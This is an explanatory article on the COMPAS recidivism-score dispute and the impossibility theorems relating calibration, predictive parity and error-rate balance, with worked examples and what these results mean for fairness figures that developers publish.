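# Calibration, Error Rates and Fairness Reporting: What the COMPAS Impossibility Results Require of AI Developers

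## The COMPAS dispute and the measures each side used

A risk score is a number a model assigns to a person to express how likely an outcome is, such as defaulting on a loan or committing another crime. Banks, hospitals and courts act on these scores, and researchers have proposed numerical tests of whether a score is fair to different groups. Most of these tests belong to one of two families. The first measures how often the predictions came true in each group. The second measures how often the model misjudged the people in each group who reoffended, or those who did not. Both seem reasonable, but when the outcome is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect score cannot give equal results across groups on both kinds of test.

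That result grew out of a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. The company behind COMPAS denied this. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) then proved separately that no imperfect score could meet both sides' demands. The proofs matter outside criminal justice because AI developers publish figures of the same kind, often in a model card, a short document that gives a model's intended use and its performance for different groups. These developers have to choose which figures to publish, and may have to defend the choice.

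### The tool and its scores

Northpointe, which now does business as equivant, first developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) in 1998. Equivant still offers it to justice agencies on its *Risk Needs Assessments* page. The tool is still in use; Severson (2026) studied its accuracy for a New Mexico jail in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*.

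The software assesses needs, such as housing, employment or treatment for substance abuse, and separately assesses risk. Descriptions of COMPAS often mention 137 questions, but according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of those items measure needs and do not enter the risk score. Northpointe treats the risk formula as a trade secret and does not disclose how the formula weighs the factors.

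COMPAS risk scores run from 1 to 10. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) explains that the software computes a raw score, then ranks it against the raw scores of a norm group, a reference sample of other offenders divided into ten roughly equal parts. Someone with a 4 therefore looks riskier than about 30 percent of the norm group and less risky than about 60 percent. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Because the scores are relative, a 7 does not mean a 70 percent chance of reoffending. The guide also warns that if the norm group consisted of very violent people, a low score for violence would not necessarily indicate a low risk of violence.

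In Broward County, Florida, courts used COMPAS scores mainly to help decide whether to release or detain a defendant before trial. Wisconsin courts used them at sentencing, which one defendant challenged before the state's highest court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). According to the opinion, available on FindLaw, Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him as high risk in all three of its categories (pretrial risk, general recidivism and violent recidivism). The report containing the scores included a warning that they were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison. The judge nonetheless cited "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized", along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, in ruling out probation.

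The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in July 2016 but restricted how judges may use the tool. Judges may not use a score to decide whether an offender is incarcerated or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether he can live safely under supervision in the community. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must also carry written cautions, including one that some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk. One of the studies the court had in mind was ProPublica's, published seven weeks earlier.

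### What ProPublica counted

Angwin and colleagues opened their article with two arrests. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old, had tried to ride off with a friend on a child's bicycle and scooter; her record consisted of juvenile misdemeanours. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old, had shoplifted tools worth about the same amount, and he had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS gave Borden a risk score of 8 and Prater a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for another theft. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, and the article relies on statistics for its main argument.

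Those appear in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Through a public records request the reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to the county's criminal records up to April 2016. For the error rates they used the 7,214 people with a full two years of follow-up. Reoffending meant a new arrest within those two years, leaving aside traffic tickets, some municipal ordinance violations and arrests for missing a court hearing. (An arrest is an imperfect record of a crime, and *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) is among the works that question how the reporters assembled the data.)

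The reporters had to turn a ten-point scale into a yes-or-no prediction before they could count errors. They set the threshold, the lowest score at which a person is flagged, at 5 and labelled everyone at or above it "higher risk". This combined COMPAS's medium and high bands. They did so because Northpointe had written in its guidance that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones.

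Once there is a threshold, everyone falls into one of four boxes, and the four counts make up what statisticians call a confusion matrix. Among the 7,214 defendants, COMPAS flagged 2,035 who reoffended and 1,282 who did not. It left unflagged 1,216 who reoffended and 2,681 who did not. The basic measures are all fractions of these numbers:

- The **base rate** is the share of the whole group for whom the outcome occurs, as recorded in the data. Here 3,251 of 7,214 people reoffended, or 45 percent.
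- The **false-positive rate** (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flagged: 1,282 of the 3,963 who did not reoffend, or 32 percent.
- The **false-negative rate** (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool did not flag: 1,216 of the 3,251 who reoffended, or 37 percent.
- The **positive predictive value** (PPV) is the share of flagged people who had the outcome: 2,035 of 3,317, or 61 percent.

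The base rate does not depend on the tool or on the threshold. The other three do.

ProPublica split the counts by race and found a false-positive rate of 44.85 percent for Black defendants and 23.45 percent for white defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, Black defendants were therefore almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a "higher risk" label. The false-negative rate was higher for white defendants, at 47.72 percent compared with 27.99 percent for Black defendants, so COMPAS had rated nearly half of the white reoffenders low risk.

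The reporters also asked whether criminal history might explain the gap. They fitted a logistic regression that modelled the odds of getting a medium or high score based on race, age, gender, prior offences, the severity of the charge and actual reoffending. They reported that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, with the other variables held constant. Because the model holds actual reoffending constant, it compares people with the same outcome, so it is the same kind of evidence as the error rates, with more controls.

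### What Northpointe answered

Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan wrote Northpointe's reply later in 2016. They argued that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure, because an official looking at a score does not know who will reoffend and wants to know how likely a flagged defendant is to do so. That probability is the positive predictive value. On this view, the tool treats Black and white defendants alike if its flags are right about equally often for both groups. Chouldechova checked the Broward data and agreed that COMPAS passes this test at ProPublica's threshold and at higher ones.

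ProPublica had already published the positive predictive values in the same tables as the error rates. It also noted that Black defendants with higher scores reoffended slightly more often than white defendants with higher scores. The table below gives the counts for both groups and the percentages calculated from them.

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Side that relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|
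| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 | |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 | |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 | |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 | |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 | |
| Base rate | 51.43% | 39.36% | |
| False-positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% | ProPublica |
| False-negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% | ProPublica |
| Positive predictive value | 62.97% | 59.13% | Northpointe |

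Each side was right about the quantity it measured. COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 Black defendants. They made up 45 percent of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, which is the figure ProPublica reported, and 37 percent of the 2,174 Black defendants whom COMPAS flagged. The 349 white defendants it wrongly flagged made up 23 percent of the 1,488 who did not reoffend and 41 percent of the 854 who were flagged. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were therefore much more likely to have been flagged, but a flag was a little more likely to be wrong if the defendant was white.

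"Equal" slightly overstates Northpointe's case. The positive predictive values differ by just under four points, which is at the edge of conventional statistical significance for samples of this size. Even if the difference is real, it is small compared with the gaps of about 20 points in the error rates, and it disadvantages white defendants.

The separate score for violent reoffending shows the same split at much lower base rates, about 14 percent for Black defendants and 9 percent for white defendants. ProPublica found false-positive rates of 38 and 18 percent, respectively, and false-negative rates of 38 and 63 percent. The positive predictive values were similar but low, at 21 and 17 percent, so a violence flag was wrong about four times in five for either group. That is a poor record whichever fairness measure one prefers.

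### Three definitions of a fair score

The dispute produced several definitions that sound alike. In the notation used here, S is a person's score and Y is the outcome, with Y = 1 if it occurs and Y = 0 if it does not. P(Y = 1 | S = s) is the share of people with score s who have the outcome.

**Calibration within groups** requires a score to mean what it says in every group. Among the people in a group who receive the score s, a fraction s must have the outcome:

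P(Y = 1 | S = s, group) = s, for every score s and every group.

If a calibrated model gives a score of 0.3 to a thousand women and a thousand men, about 300 people in each group will have the outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues use this definition of calibration. Chouldechova's weaker definition requires only that people with the same score have the outcome equally often in both groups, even if that frequency differs from the score.

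COMPAS can meet only the weaker version as it stands, because its scores are ranks and not probabilities. To meet the stronger version, one can relabel each of the ten scores with the share of people at that score who reoffend. If 60 percent of people with a score of 7 reoffend in both groups, the 7 becomes 0.6. Chouldechova found that COMPAS approximately satisfies her condition for Black and white defendants, which is what people mean when they say that COMPAS is calibrated by race. Other critics of ProPublica had reached the same result by regression.

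**Predictive parity** requires the positive predictive value at the threshold in use to be the same in every group. With t for the threshold:

P(Y = 1 | S ≥ t, group A) = P(Y = 1 | S ≥ t, group B).

This is Northpointe's test.

**Error-rate balance**, which many computer scientists call equalized odds, requires equal false-positive rates and equal false-negative rates:

P(S ≥ t | Y = 0, group A) = P(S ≥ t | Y = 0, group B), and

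P(S < t | Y = 1, group A) = P(S < t | Y = 1, group B).

ProPublica's analysis implies this standard. It conditions on the outcome, whereas calibration and predictive parity condition on the score. Kleinberg and colleagues use a version that needs no threshold, which requires the average score to be the same in each group among people without the outcome, and likewise among people with it.

Another criterion, **statistical parity**, requires the tool to flag the same share of each group, regardless of outcomes. COMPAS falls far short of this, since it flagged 59 percent of Black defendants and 35 percent of white ones. Chouldechova considers the criterion well suited to hiring or admissions but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. Neither side in the dispute based its case on it.

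Calibration and predictive parity are different properties, though both start from the prediction and many accounts of the dispute treat them as one. Calibration concerns each score separately, whereas the positive predictive value averages over everyone at or above the threshold, so it also depends on how many people have each score. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives flagged people a score of either 0.5 or 0.8 and flags 400 people in each of two groups. In group A, 100 of them have a 0.5 and 300 have a 0.8, so 50 + 240 = 290 will have the outcome and the positive predictive value is 72.5 percent. In group B, 300 have a 0.5 and 100 have a 0.8, so 150 + 80 = 230 will have the outcome and the value is 57.5 percent. Predictive parity fails by 15 percentage points even though each score corresponds to the same outcome rate in both groups.

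Predictive parity can also hold without calibration. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to 200 people and 0.8 to 200 people in each group, and the tool flags everyone with either score. In group A the scores are accurate, so 100 and 160 people have the outcome. In group B, 160 of those with a 0.5 have the outcome, but only 100 of those with a 0.8 do. The positive predictive value is 65 percent in both groups, so a developer could truthfully report predictive parity even though the scores are misleading for group B. Calibration guarantees predictive parity when the score has only two values and the tool flags everyone with the higher one. Even then, predictive parity does not guarantee calibration, because it places no condition on the people with the lower score.

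Specialists have made this mistake too. In the 2016 version of her paper, Chouldechova wrote that calibration implies equal positive predictive values. In the 2017 version, she wrote that a well-calibrated score can fail predictive parity and explained why. This may have happened to a small degree in the Broward data. ProPublica found that Black defendants were spread evenly across the ten scores, while white defendants were concentrated at the low end. If flagged white defendants also had scores closer to the threshold on average, a score calibrated for both groups would still have a somewhat lower positive predictive value for white defendants, which is the direction of the four-point gap.

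If Northpointe had published a fairness report on COMPAS using test data from Broward County, most readers would have thought the tool close to even-handed if the report gave the figures 63 and 59 percent, and the opposite if it gave 45 and 23 percent. Both pairs of figures would have been accurate, and a reader given only one pair could not have worked out the other. Anyone who publishes fairness figures for a model therefore faces the question of whether they must choose a family of measures and justify the choice, or can publish both and leave the judgement to someone else.

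## What the impossibility theorems prove

Chouldechova published an equation that relates a tool's false-positive rate to its positive predictive value, its false-negative rate and the base rate. The conflict between Northpointe's test and ProPublica's follows directly from this equation.

### The equation that links the measures

In a group of N people with base rate p, the true positives (TP) are the people the tool flagged correctly, and the false positives (FP) are those it flagged wrongly.

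1. In this group, pN people have the outcome. The tool misses a share FNR of them and flags the rest, so TP = (1 − FNR) × pN.
2. Of the flagged people, a share PPV had the outcome and a share 1 − PPV did not. For every true positive there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, so FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The false-positive rate is FP divided by the number of people without the outcome, which is (1 − p)N.

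Putting the first line into the second and the second into the third makes N cancel:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Chouldechova's paper states the equation without showing how it is derived. Carnegie Mellon University's course notes *Algorithmic Fairness (Lecture 15)* (2021) derive the same equation from conditional probabilities.

The factor p/(1 − p) is the odds of the outcome in the group, (1 − PPV)/PPV is the number of wrong flags for each correct one, and 1 − FNR is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool flags. If a tool has the same positive predictive value and false-negative rate in two groups, the last two factors are equal, so the ratio of the groups' false-positive rates equals the ratio of their odds. If the base rates differ, so do the false-positive rates. Chouldechova's impossibility result is therefore that predictive parity rules out error-rate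 balance when base rates are unequal. She notes that Corbett-Davies and colleagues reached the same conclusion at about the same time.

The counts that ProPublica published for Broward County give these values:

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of reoffending, p/(1 − p) | 1.059 | 0.649 | 1.63 |
| Wrong flags per correct flag, (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.588 | 0.691 | 0.85 |
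| Share of reoffenders flagged, 1 − FNR | 0.720 | 0.523 | 1.38 |
| Product of the three: false-positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% | 1.91 |

The products must match ProPublica's false-positive rates because the equation is true of any confusion matrix with at least one true positive. The equation is more useful for showing where the gap comes from. If COMPAS had had the same positive predictive value and false-negative rate for both groups, the base rates alone would have made the false-positive rate 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91. It was higher because COMPAS also caught a larger share of Black reoffenders, though its flags were slightly more accurate for Black defendants, which partly offset the increase.

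Chouldechova calls the differences in error rates "a direct consequence" of using a tool with predictive parity on groups that reoffend at different rates. The equation supports the slightly weaker claim that the groups' false-positive or false-negative rates had to differ, but the base rates do not determine how large each difference is.

According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, a processing error inflated the number of reoffenders in the two-year file by more than 40 percent, so the base rates of 51 and 39 percent are too high. Corrected counts would change the numbers in the equation, but it would still hold.

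Moving the threshold does not remove the conflict either. Chouldechova found unequal error rates across the range of COMPAS thresholds, including the higher one that some of ProPublica's critics preferred. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk.

The equation also implies that if the error rates are equal, the positive predictive values cannot be. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) shows this with invented figures for people on parole. Among 1,000 women, 500 fail on parole and the tool flags 300 of them. It also flags 200 of the 500 who succeed. The figures for men are the same, except that twice as many fail, both flagged and unflagged. Both error rates are 40 percent for both sexes, but the positive predictive value is 60 percent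 for women and 75 percent for men. Among those predicted to succeed, 40 percent of the women and 57 percent of the men fail, so predictions of success are less accurate for men.

They then adjust the tool for men so that it flags 800 of the 1,000 who fail. A prediction of success is now wrong 40 percent of the time for both men and women, but the false-negative rate for men has dropped to 20 percent, half the rate for women.

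### An example with two groups

A small example shows what happens when someone tries to repair the imbalance. Groups A and B have 1,000 people each, with base rates of 50 and 30 percent. A model gives everyone a score of either 0.7 or 0.2, calibrated within both groups, and the tool flags people who score 0.7.

These facts already determine how many people get each score. If h people in group A score 0.7, calibration requires 0.7h + 0.2(1,000 − h) = 500, so h is 600. In group B the right-hand side is 300 and h is 200. The rest is counting:

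| | Group A | Group B | Group B after flagging 30% of low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, had the outcome | 420 | 140 | 188 |
| Flagged, did not | 180 | 60 | 252 |
| Not flagged, had the outcome | 80 | 160 | 112 |
| Not flagged, did not | 320 | 640 | 448 |
| Positive predictive value | 70% | 70% | 42.7% |
| False-positive rate | 36% | 8.6% | 36% |
| False-negative rate | 16% | 53.3% | 37.3% |

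In both groups, people to whom this model gives a score of 0.7 have a 70 percent chance of the outcome, and so do people it flags. Although nobody built a bias into the model, people in group A who will not have the outcome are four times as likely to be flagged as their counterparts in group B, and the model fails to flag more than half of the people in group B who will have it.

Suppose the flag brings a penalty, and the developer wants the false-positive rates to match. The low scorers in group B all have the same score, so the developer can only choose which of them to flag at random. Flagging 30 percent of them adds 240 people, of whom 48 have the outcome and 192 do not. The false-positive rate in group B rises to 36 percent, the same as in group A. More than half of the flags in group B are now wrong, and the false-negative rates are still 21 points apart.

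To match the false-negative rates, the developer would have to randomly flag even more of group B's low scorers (70 percent). This would raise the group's false-positive rate to 72.6 percent and lower its positive predictive value to 33.2 percent.

Error-rate balance is still possible if the developer is willing to make the tool worse for group A too. The developer could flag a random sample of about two-thirds of group A's high scorers, and flag all of group B's high scorers plus a random sixth of its low scorers. Both groups would then have a false-positive rate of 23.8 percent and a false-negative rate of 44.4 percent, but the positive predictive value would be 70 percent in group A and 50 percent in group B.

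No model, however accurate, could keep group B's positive predictive value at 70 percent while matching group A's false-positive rate of 36 percent. By Chouldechova's equation, it would have to correctly flag 196 percent of the people in group B who have the outcome.

### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's result applies to flags, but many tools give the score itself to a judge or a doctor, who then makes the decision. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a theorem for that case. It combines calibration within groups with two conditions on average scores. The average must be the same in both groups among people without the outcome (balance for the negative class) and among people with it (balance for the positive class).

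Kleinberg and colleagues model a risk tool in very general terms. The tool has a list of features for each person and cannot distinguish people whose features are identical. It sorts people into bins by their features, splitting identical people between bins at random if necessary, and gives each bin a score. Kleinberg and colleagues assume the tool is given the exact share of people with any given set of features who will have the outcome. Real models have to estimate this share, so the theorem is about the best case.

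"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" proves that a score can meet three conditions at once only if the two groups have the same base rate or the features allow perfect prediction. The conditions are that the score is calibrated within each group, that people who have the predicted outcome get the same average score in both groups, and that people who don't have the outcome also get the same average score in both groups.

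The proof begins with calibration. In a bin with a score of 0.7, 70 percent of the members of each group have the outcome, so each group's scores in that bin add up to the number of its members there with the outcome. The same is true of every other bin, so a group's total score equals its number of members with the outcome, and its average score equals its base rate. In group A of the example, the total score is 600 × 0.7 + 400 × 0.2 = 500.

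Now let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. People without the outcome make up a share 1 − p of the group, so

(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, p/(1 − p) differs between the groups, so the equation can hold for both only if 1 − y is zero, which gives y = 1 and x = 0. Since scores range from 0 to 1, everyone with the outcome must have scored exactly 1 and everyone without it exactly 0, which is perfect prediction. On a graph of x against y, each group's equation is a straight line, and lines for different base rates cross only at x = 0, y = 1.

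In the two-group example, people with the outcome have an average score of 0.62 in group A and 0.43 in group B. People without it average 0.38 and 0.24. Each group's two averages lie on that group's line, but both balance conditions fail because the averages differ between groups.

The algebra up to y = 1 uses calibration only to establish that each group's average score equals its base rate. A model whose individual scores were badly off could meet this much weaker condition, and the conflict would still arise. Loosening the calibration requirement therefore does not obviously avoid the conflict. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) credits Stewart and colleagues (2024) with showing that equal error rates are also incompatible with a weaker form of calibration.

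Falling back on statistical parity does not help, because for scores it requires the two groups to have the same average, and calibration has already fixed those averages at 0.5 and 0.3. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that statistical parity also conflicts with the two balance conditions when base rates differ. If people with the outcome average the same score in both groups, and so do people without it, the group with a larger share of its people in the higher-scoring category has a higher overall average.

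### Where the two results part

Chouldechova's theorem assumes predictive parity at one threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues require calibration at every score, and they balance average scores rather than error rates at a threshold. Many accounts treat the two results as one theorem, usually in the form "a calibrated score cannot have equal error rates", which is less precise than either.

Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity, and *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) notes that even the true probabilities can violate it once someone applies a threshold to them. The two-group example has both properties only because everyone the tool flags has the same score.

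A calibrated score can have equal error rates at a single threshold even when base rates differ. For example, a model might score two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50 percent in group A and 30 percent in group B. In group A, it gives 500 people a score of 0.8 and 500 a score of 0.2. In group B, it gives 380 people a score of 0.63 and 620 a score of 0.10. All four scores are calibrated, apart from rounding. At a threshold of 0.5, the model flags 400 of the 500 people in group A who have the outcome and 100 of the 500 who do not. In group B, it flags 240 of the 300 who have the outcome and 140 of the 700 who do not. The false-positive and false-negative rates are therefore both 20 percent in each group.

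Both theorems still hold. The positive predictive values are 80 and 63 percent, so predictive parity fails, as Chouldechova's equation requires. The average scores of people with the outcome are 0.68 and 0.52, so balance for the positive class fails too. When base rates differ, an imperfect calibrated score cannot have equal error rates at every threshold. If it did, people with the same outcome would have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and therefore the same average score, which the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues rules out.

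Chouldechova's result also has an exception that theirs does not. The first version of Chouldechova's paper states the equation for positive predictive values strictly between 0 and 1. If a tool never flags anyone wrongly, its positive predictive value is 1 and its false-positive rate is zero, whatever the base rate. A tool that flags 60 percent of the people with the outcome in each of groups A and B, and nobody else, therefore has predictive parity and error-rate balance, even though it misses the other 40 percent. But 28.6 percent of unflagged people in group A have the outcome, compared with 14.6 percent in group B, so the tool fails calibration when flagged and unflagged are treated as its two scores.

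### Equalising one kind of error

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) asked in *On Fairness and Calibration* how much error-rate balance a developer can keep without giving up calibration. They use error rates calculated directly from the scores, without a threshold. The generalised false-positive rate is the average score of people without the outcome, which is x in the proof above. The generalised false-negative rate is 1 minus the average score of people with the outcome, or 1 − y. For a tool that gives only scores of 0 and 1, these are the ordinary error rates.

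For a calibrated score, the earlier equation fixes the ratio between the two generalised error rates at the group's odds, so they rise and fall together. Both are zero for a perfect score. Among calibrated scores, they are highest for one that gives everyone in the group the group's base rate, which does not distinguish between individuals.

A developer who wants to equalise only the false-positive rates can therefore look for a point on each group's line with the same false-positive rate. Pleiss and colleagues assume that the developer already has the best calibrated score available for each group, so the developer cannot improve the score for the group with the higher false-positive rate and has to make the other group's score worse. Their method picks people at random from the group with the lower false-positive rate and replaces their scores with that group's base rate. This preserves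 calibration because people picked at random have the outcome at the base rate.

"On Fairness and Calibration" gives a method for equalising one error rate between groups and proves that no other calibrated solution has fewer errors. The method can also equalise a weighted sum of the two error rates, if a developer cares about both. If the developer tries to equalise two different sums at once, the impossibility result applies again.

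It may be impossible to equalise even one error rate across groups while keeping scores calibrated. In the two-group example, the generalised false-positive rates are 0.38 in group A and 0.24 in group B. Withholding information can raise group B's rate only to 0.30, the rate if everyone in the group receives the base rate as their score. The false-negative rates can't be equalised this way either, because group B's is 0.57 and group A's can't rise above 0.50.

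Suppose instead that the model is better for group A and gives half its members a score of 0.85 and the other half 0.15, while remaining calibrated. Group A's generalised false-positive rate is now 0.255, only slightly above group B's 0.243, and the method works. But to close that gap of about one percentage point, the developer has to discard the scores of 21 percent of group B, which widens the gap in false-negative rates from 31 to 34 percentage points.

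Pleiss and colleagues tried the method on three datasets, and it did well on only one of them:

- **Income.** The models predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and the aim was equal false-negative rates for women and men. The method achieved this, but the gap in false-positive rates grew and overall errors rose.
- **Heart disease.** The groups were middle-aged and older adults, and the aim was to equalise a sum in which a missed case counted three times as much as a false alarm. The two groups' sums were nearly equal to begin with, so the method had little to do and cost little.
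- **Reoffending.** The aim was to equalise the false-positive rates of COMPAS for Black and white defendants. The method could not do it. Matching the rates would have required a score for white defendants worse than giving every one of them the base rate.

Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that most people would object to randomly discarding some people's medical or criminal risk scores. They suggest that in practice it may be better to pursue either calibration or equal error rates than a compromise between them. This advice is about building a model and doesn't address which figures its developer should report. For COMPAS, they think the most useful change would be to get more data or better features for the group with the higher error rate, since reducing that group's errors would also narrow the gap.

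### Assumptions and limits

The theorems depend on the following assumptions:

- There are only two outcomes. For outcomes that vary by degree, such as the cost of a patient's care, differences between groups at one level can offset differences at another. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) recovers the impossibility under two further conditions. As the outcome rises, one group's share of the people with that outcome must only rise or only fall, and the average prediction must not change by more than the outcome does.
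- The base rates differ in the data, and each group contains people with and without the outcome. The proofs take the recorded outcomes as given. They apply whether the difference reflects behaviour, policing or clerical error.
- Prediction is imperfect and, for Chouldechova's result, the tool makes at least one false positive and at least one true positive.
- The equalities are exact, although Kleinberg and colleagues also prove a version for conditions that hold approximately.

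Both theorems apply whether the scores come from a judge's intuition or a neural network. Leaving race out of the model does not remove the constraint, and neither does using a different threshold for each group, because Chouldechova's equation applies to each group separately.

The theorems do not establish any of the following:

- That one measure is the right test of fairness. Kleinberg and colleagues say explicitly that they are not recommending how to resolve the conflict.
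- That a developer cannot compute or publish all the measures. The proofs limit the values those measures can take together.
- That equal base rates make a score fair. They make it possible to meet all the conditions, but a model that predicts well for one group and poorly for another will still have unequal error rates.
- That the gaps in any particular tool are as small as they could be. A developer who blames unequal error rates on unequal base rates still has to show how much of the gap the base rates explain.

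## How large the conflict is and when it can be avoided

The smallest possible gaps between two groups depend largely on the score's accuracy and the difference in base rates. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin) combines accuracy and the difference in base rates in an exact equation. For a yes-or-no outcome, the equation requires only that the score be globally calibrated. This means, for example, that 30 percent of the people with a score of 0.3 have the outcome, counting both groups together. Such a score can still be too high for one group and too low for the other.

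### The accounting identity

For two groups A and B, the identity is:

error imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group prevalence.

- **Error imbalance** compares people with the same outcome. Among people who have the outcome, subtract group B's average score from group A's. Do the same among people who don't have it, then add the two gaps, each multiplied by a weight.
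- **Miscalibration** compares people with the same score. At each score, subtract the share of group B that has the outcome from the share of group A that has it, then add up the weighted gaps.
- **Mean squared error** measures inaccuracy. Count the outcome as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not, take the difference between each person's outcome and score, square it, and average over everyone.
- **Difference in group prevalence** is group A's share of the people with the outcome minus its share of the people without it. It is zero when the base rates are equal.

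Each gap's weight is the fraction of the population in that category (for example, everyone with a score of 0.7), times group A's share of the category, times group B's share. A gap has little weight if the category is small or if nearly everyone in it belongs to one group.

In the earlier example, two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50 and 30 percent, and everyone gets a calibrated score of 0.7 or 0.2. The mean squared error is 0.18. Group A makes up 62.5 percent of the people with the outcome and 41.7 percent of those without it, a difference of 0.2083. The right-hand side is therefore 0.18 × 0.2083 = 0.0375.

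The score is calibrated within both groups, so miscalibration is zero and error imbalance must account for all of the 0.0375. Among people with the outcome, the average score is 0.62 in group A and 0.433 in group B. This gap has a weight of 0.094 and contributes 0.0175. Among people without the outcome, the average score is 0.38 in group A and 0.243 in group B. This gap has a weight of 0.146 and contributes 0.02.

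The same example shows why an inaccurate score causes imbalance. Calibration fixes the groups' average scores at 0.5 and 0.3, a gap of 0.2. Across both groups, the average score is only 0.25 higher for people with the outcome than for people without it. Group A has 20 percentage points more people with the outcome, which explains 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 of the gap. The other 0.15 has to come from group A's members scoring higher than group B's members with the same outcome. A perfect score would separate the two outcomes by a full point, so the difference in base rates would explain the whole gap.

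The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues follows directly from the identity. If every gap on the left side is zero, then either the mean squared error is zero or the base rates are equal. The identity also applies when the gaps are not zero. For a fixed population, halving the mean squared error halves the total on the left side.

Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget", but it is a net figure, because a gap that disadvantages one group can cancel a gap that disadvantages the other. Suppose both groups have a base rate of 50 percent. A calibrated model gives half of group A a score of 0.9 and half 0.1, but can only give group B scores of 0.6 and 0.4. People without the outcome have an average score of 0.18 in group A and 0.48 in group B, which is a serious disadvantage for group B if a high score brings a penalty. People with the outcome have average scores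 of 0.82 and 0.52, a gap of the same size in the other direction. Because the base rates are equal, the budget is zero, even though both gaps are 30 points. The budget is best read as a minimum for the sum of the weighted gaps when their signs are ignored, and that sum can be much larger.

### Moving unfairness from one measure to another

If the accuracy of a globally calibrated score stays the same, a developer can only move the total between measures. Reducing accuracy makes the total larger. The two-group example shows both effects. The previous section equalised the example's error rates by partly randomising who was flagged. Elzayn and Goldin extend the identity to flags by treating a flag as a score with two values, the overall outcome rates among flagged and unflagged people. The table applies this version to the example before and after the change, and to the flags in ProPublica's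 COMPAS data for Black and white defendants.

| | Example, original flags | Example, equal error rates | COMPAS flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.180 | 0.215 | 0.226 |
| Difference in group prevalence | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0.116 |
| Total | 0.0375 | 0.0448 | 0.0263 |
| Imbalance, people with the outcome | 0.0175 | 0 | 0.0062 |
| Imbalance, people without it | 0.0200 | 0 | 0.0085 |
| Miscalibration, flagged people | 0 | 0.0181 | 0.0038 |
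| Miscalibration, unflagged people | 0 | 0.0267 | 0.0078 |

Equalising the error rates removed all the imbalance but added a larger amount of miscalibration. The total rose by 19 percent because the random flags made the tool less accurate.

For COMPAS, error imbalance makes up 56 percent of the total and miscalibration 44 percent. Two-thirds of the miscalibration comes from unflagged defendants, of whom 35 percent of the Black defendants and 29 percent of the white defendants reoffended. Northpointe's measure leaves this gap out because it covers only people with a flag. (The calculation discards the differences between scores on the same side of the threshold, so it does not contradict Chouldechova's finding that the ten-point score is roughly calibrated.)

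Elzayn and Goldin also tested existing fairness methods. They trained new models on the COMPAS data and on three other standard datasets covering income, German credit and a Portuguese bank's marketing. They first gave the models more and more features, and as accuracy improved, the total fell along the line the identity predicts. Because the identity is a mathematical certainty, the match mainly shows that one can estimate its terms from samples of ordinary size.

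In their second, more informative experiment, they applied methods from Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, two open-source packages for making models fairer, and also trained logistic regressions with a penalty for error imbalance. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other, and they usually reduced accuracy, so total unfairness grew. Strengthening the penalty reduced imbalance but increased miscalibration. On the COMPAS data, penalising imbalance only among people who reoffended reversed the direction of the imbalance among people who did not.

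The methods can still be useful despite these results. A hospital, for example, may gladly accept worse calibration in order to miss fewer cases. But a developer who reports only the measure that a method targeted will usually report an improvement and leave out what got worse.

### When small tolerances are enough

Few people would call a tool unfair because its error rates differ by one percentage point between groups. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) concluded that a tool can often meet several fairness criteria at once if small gaps are acceptable.

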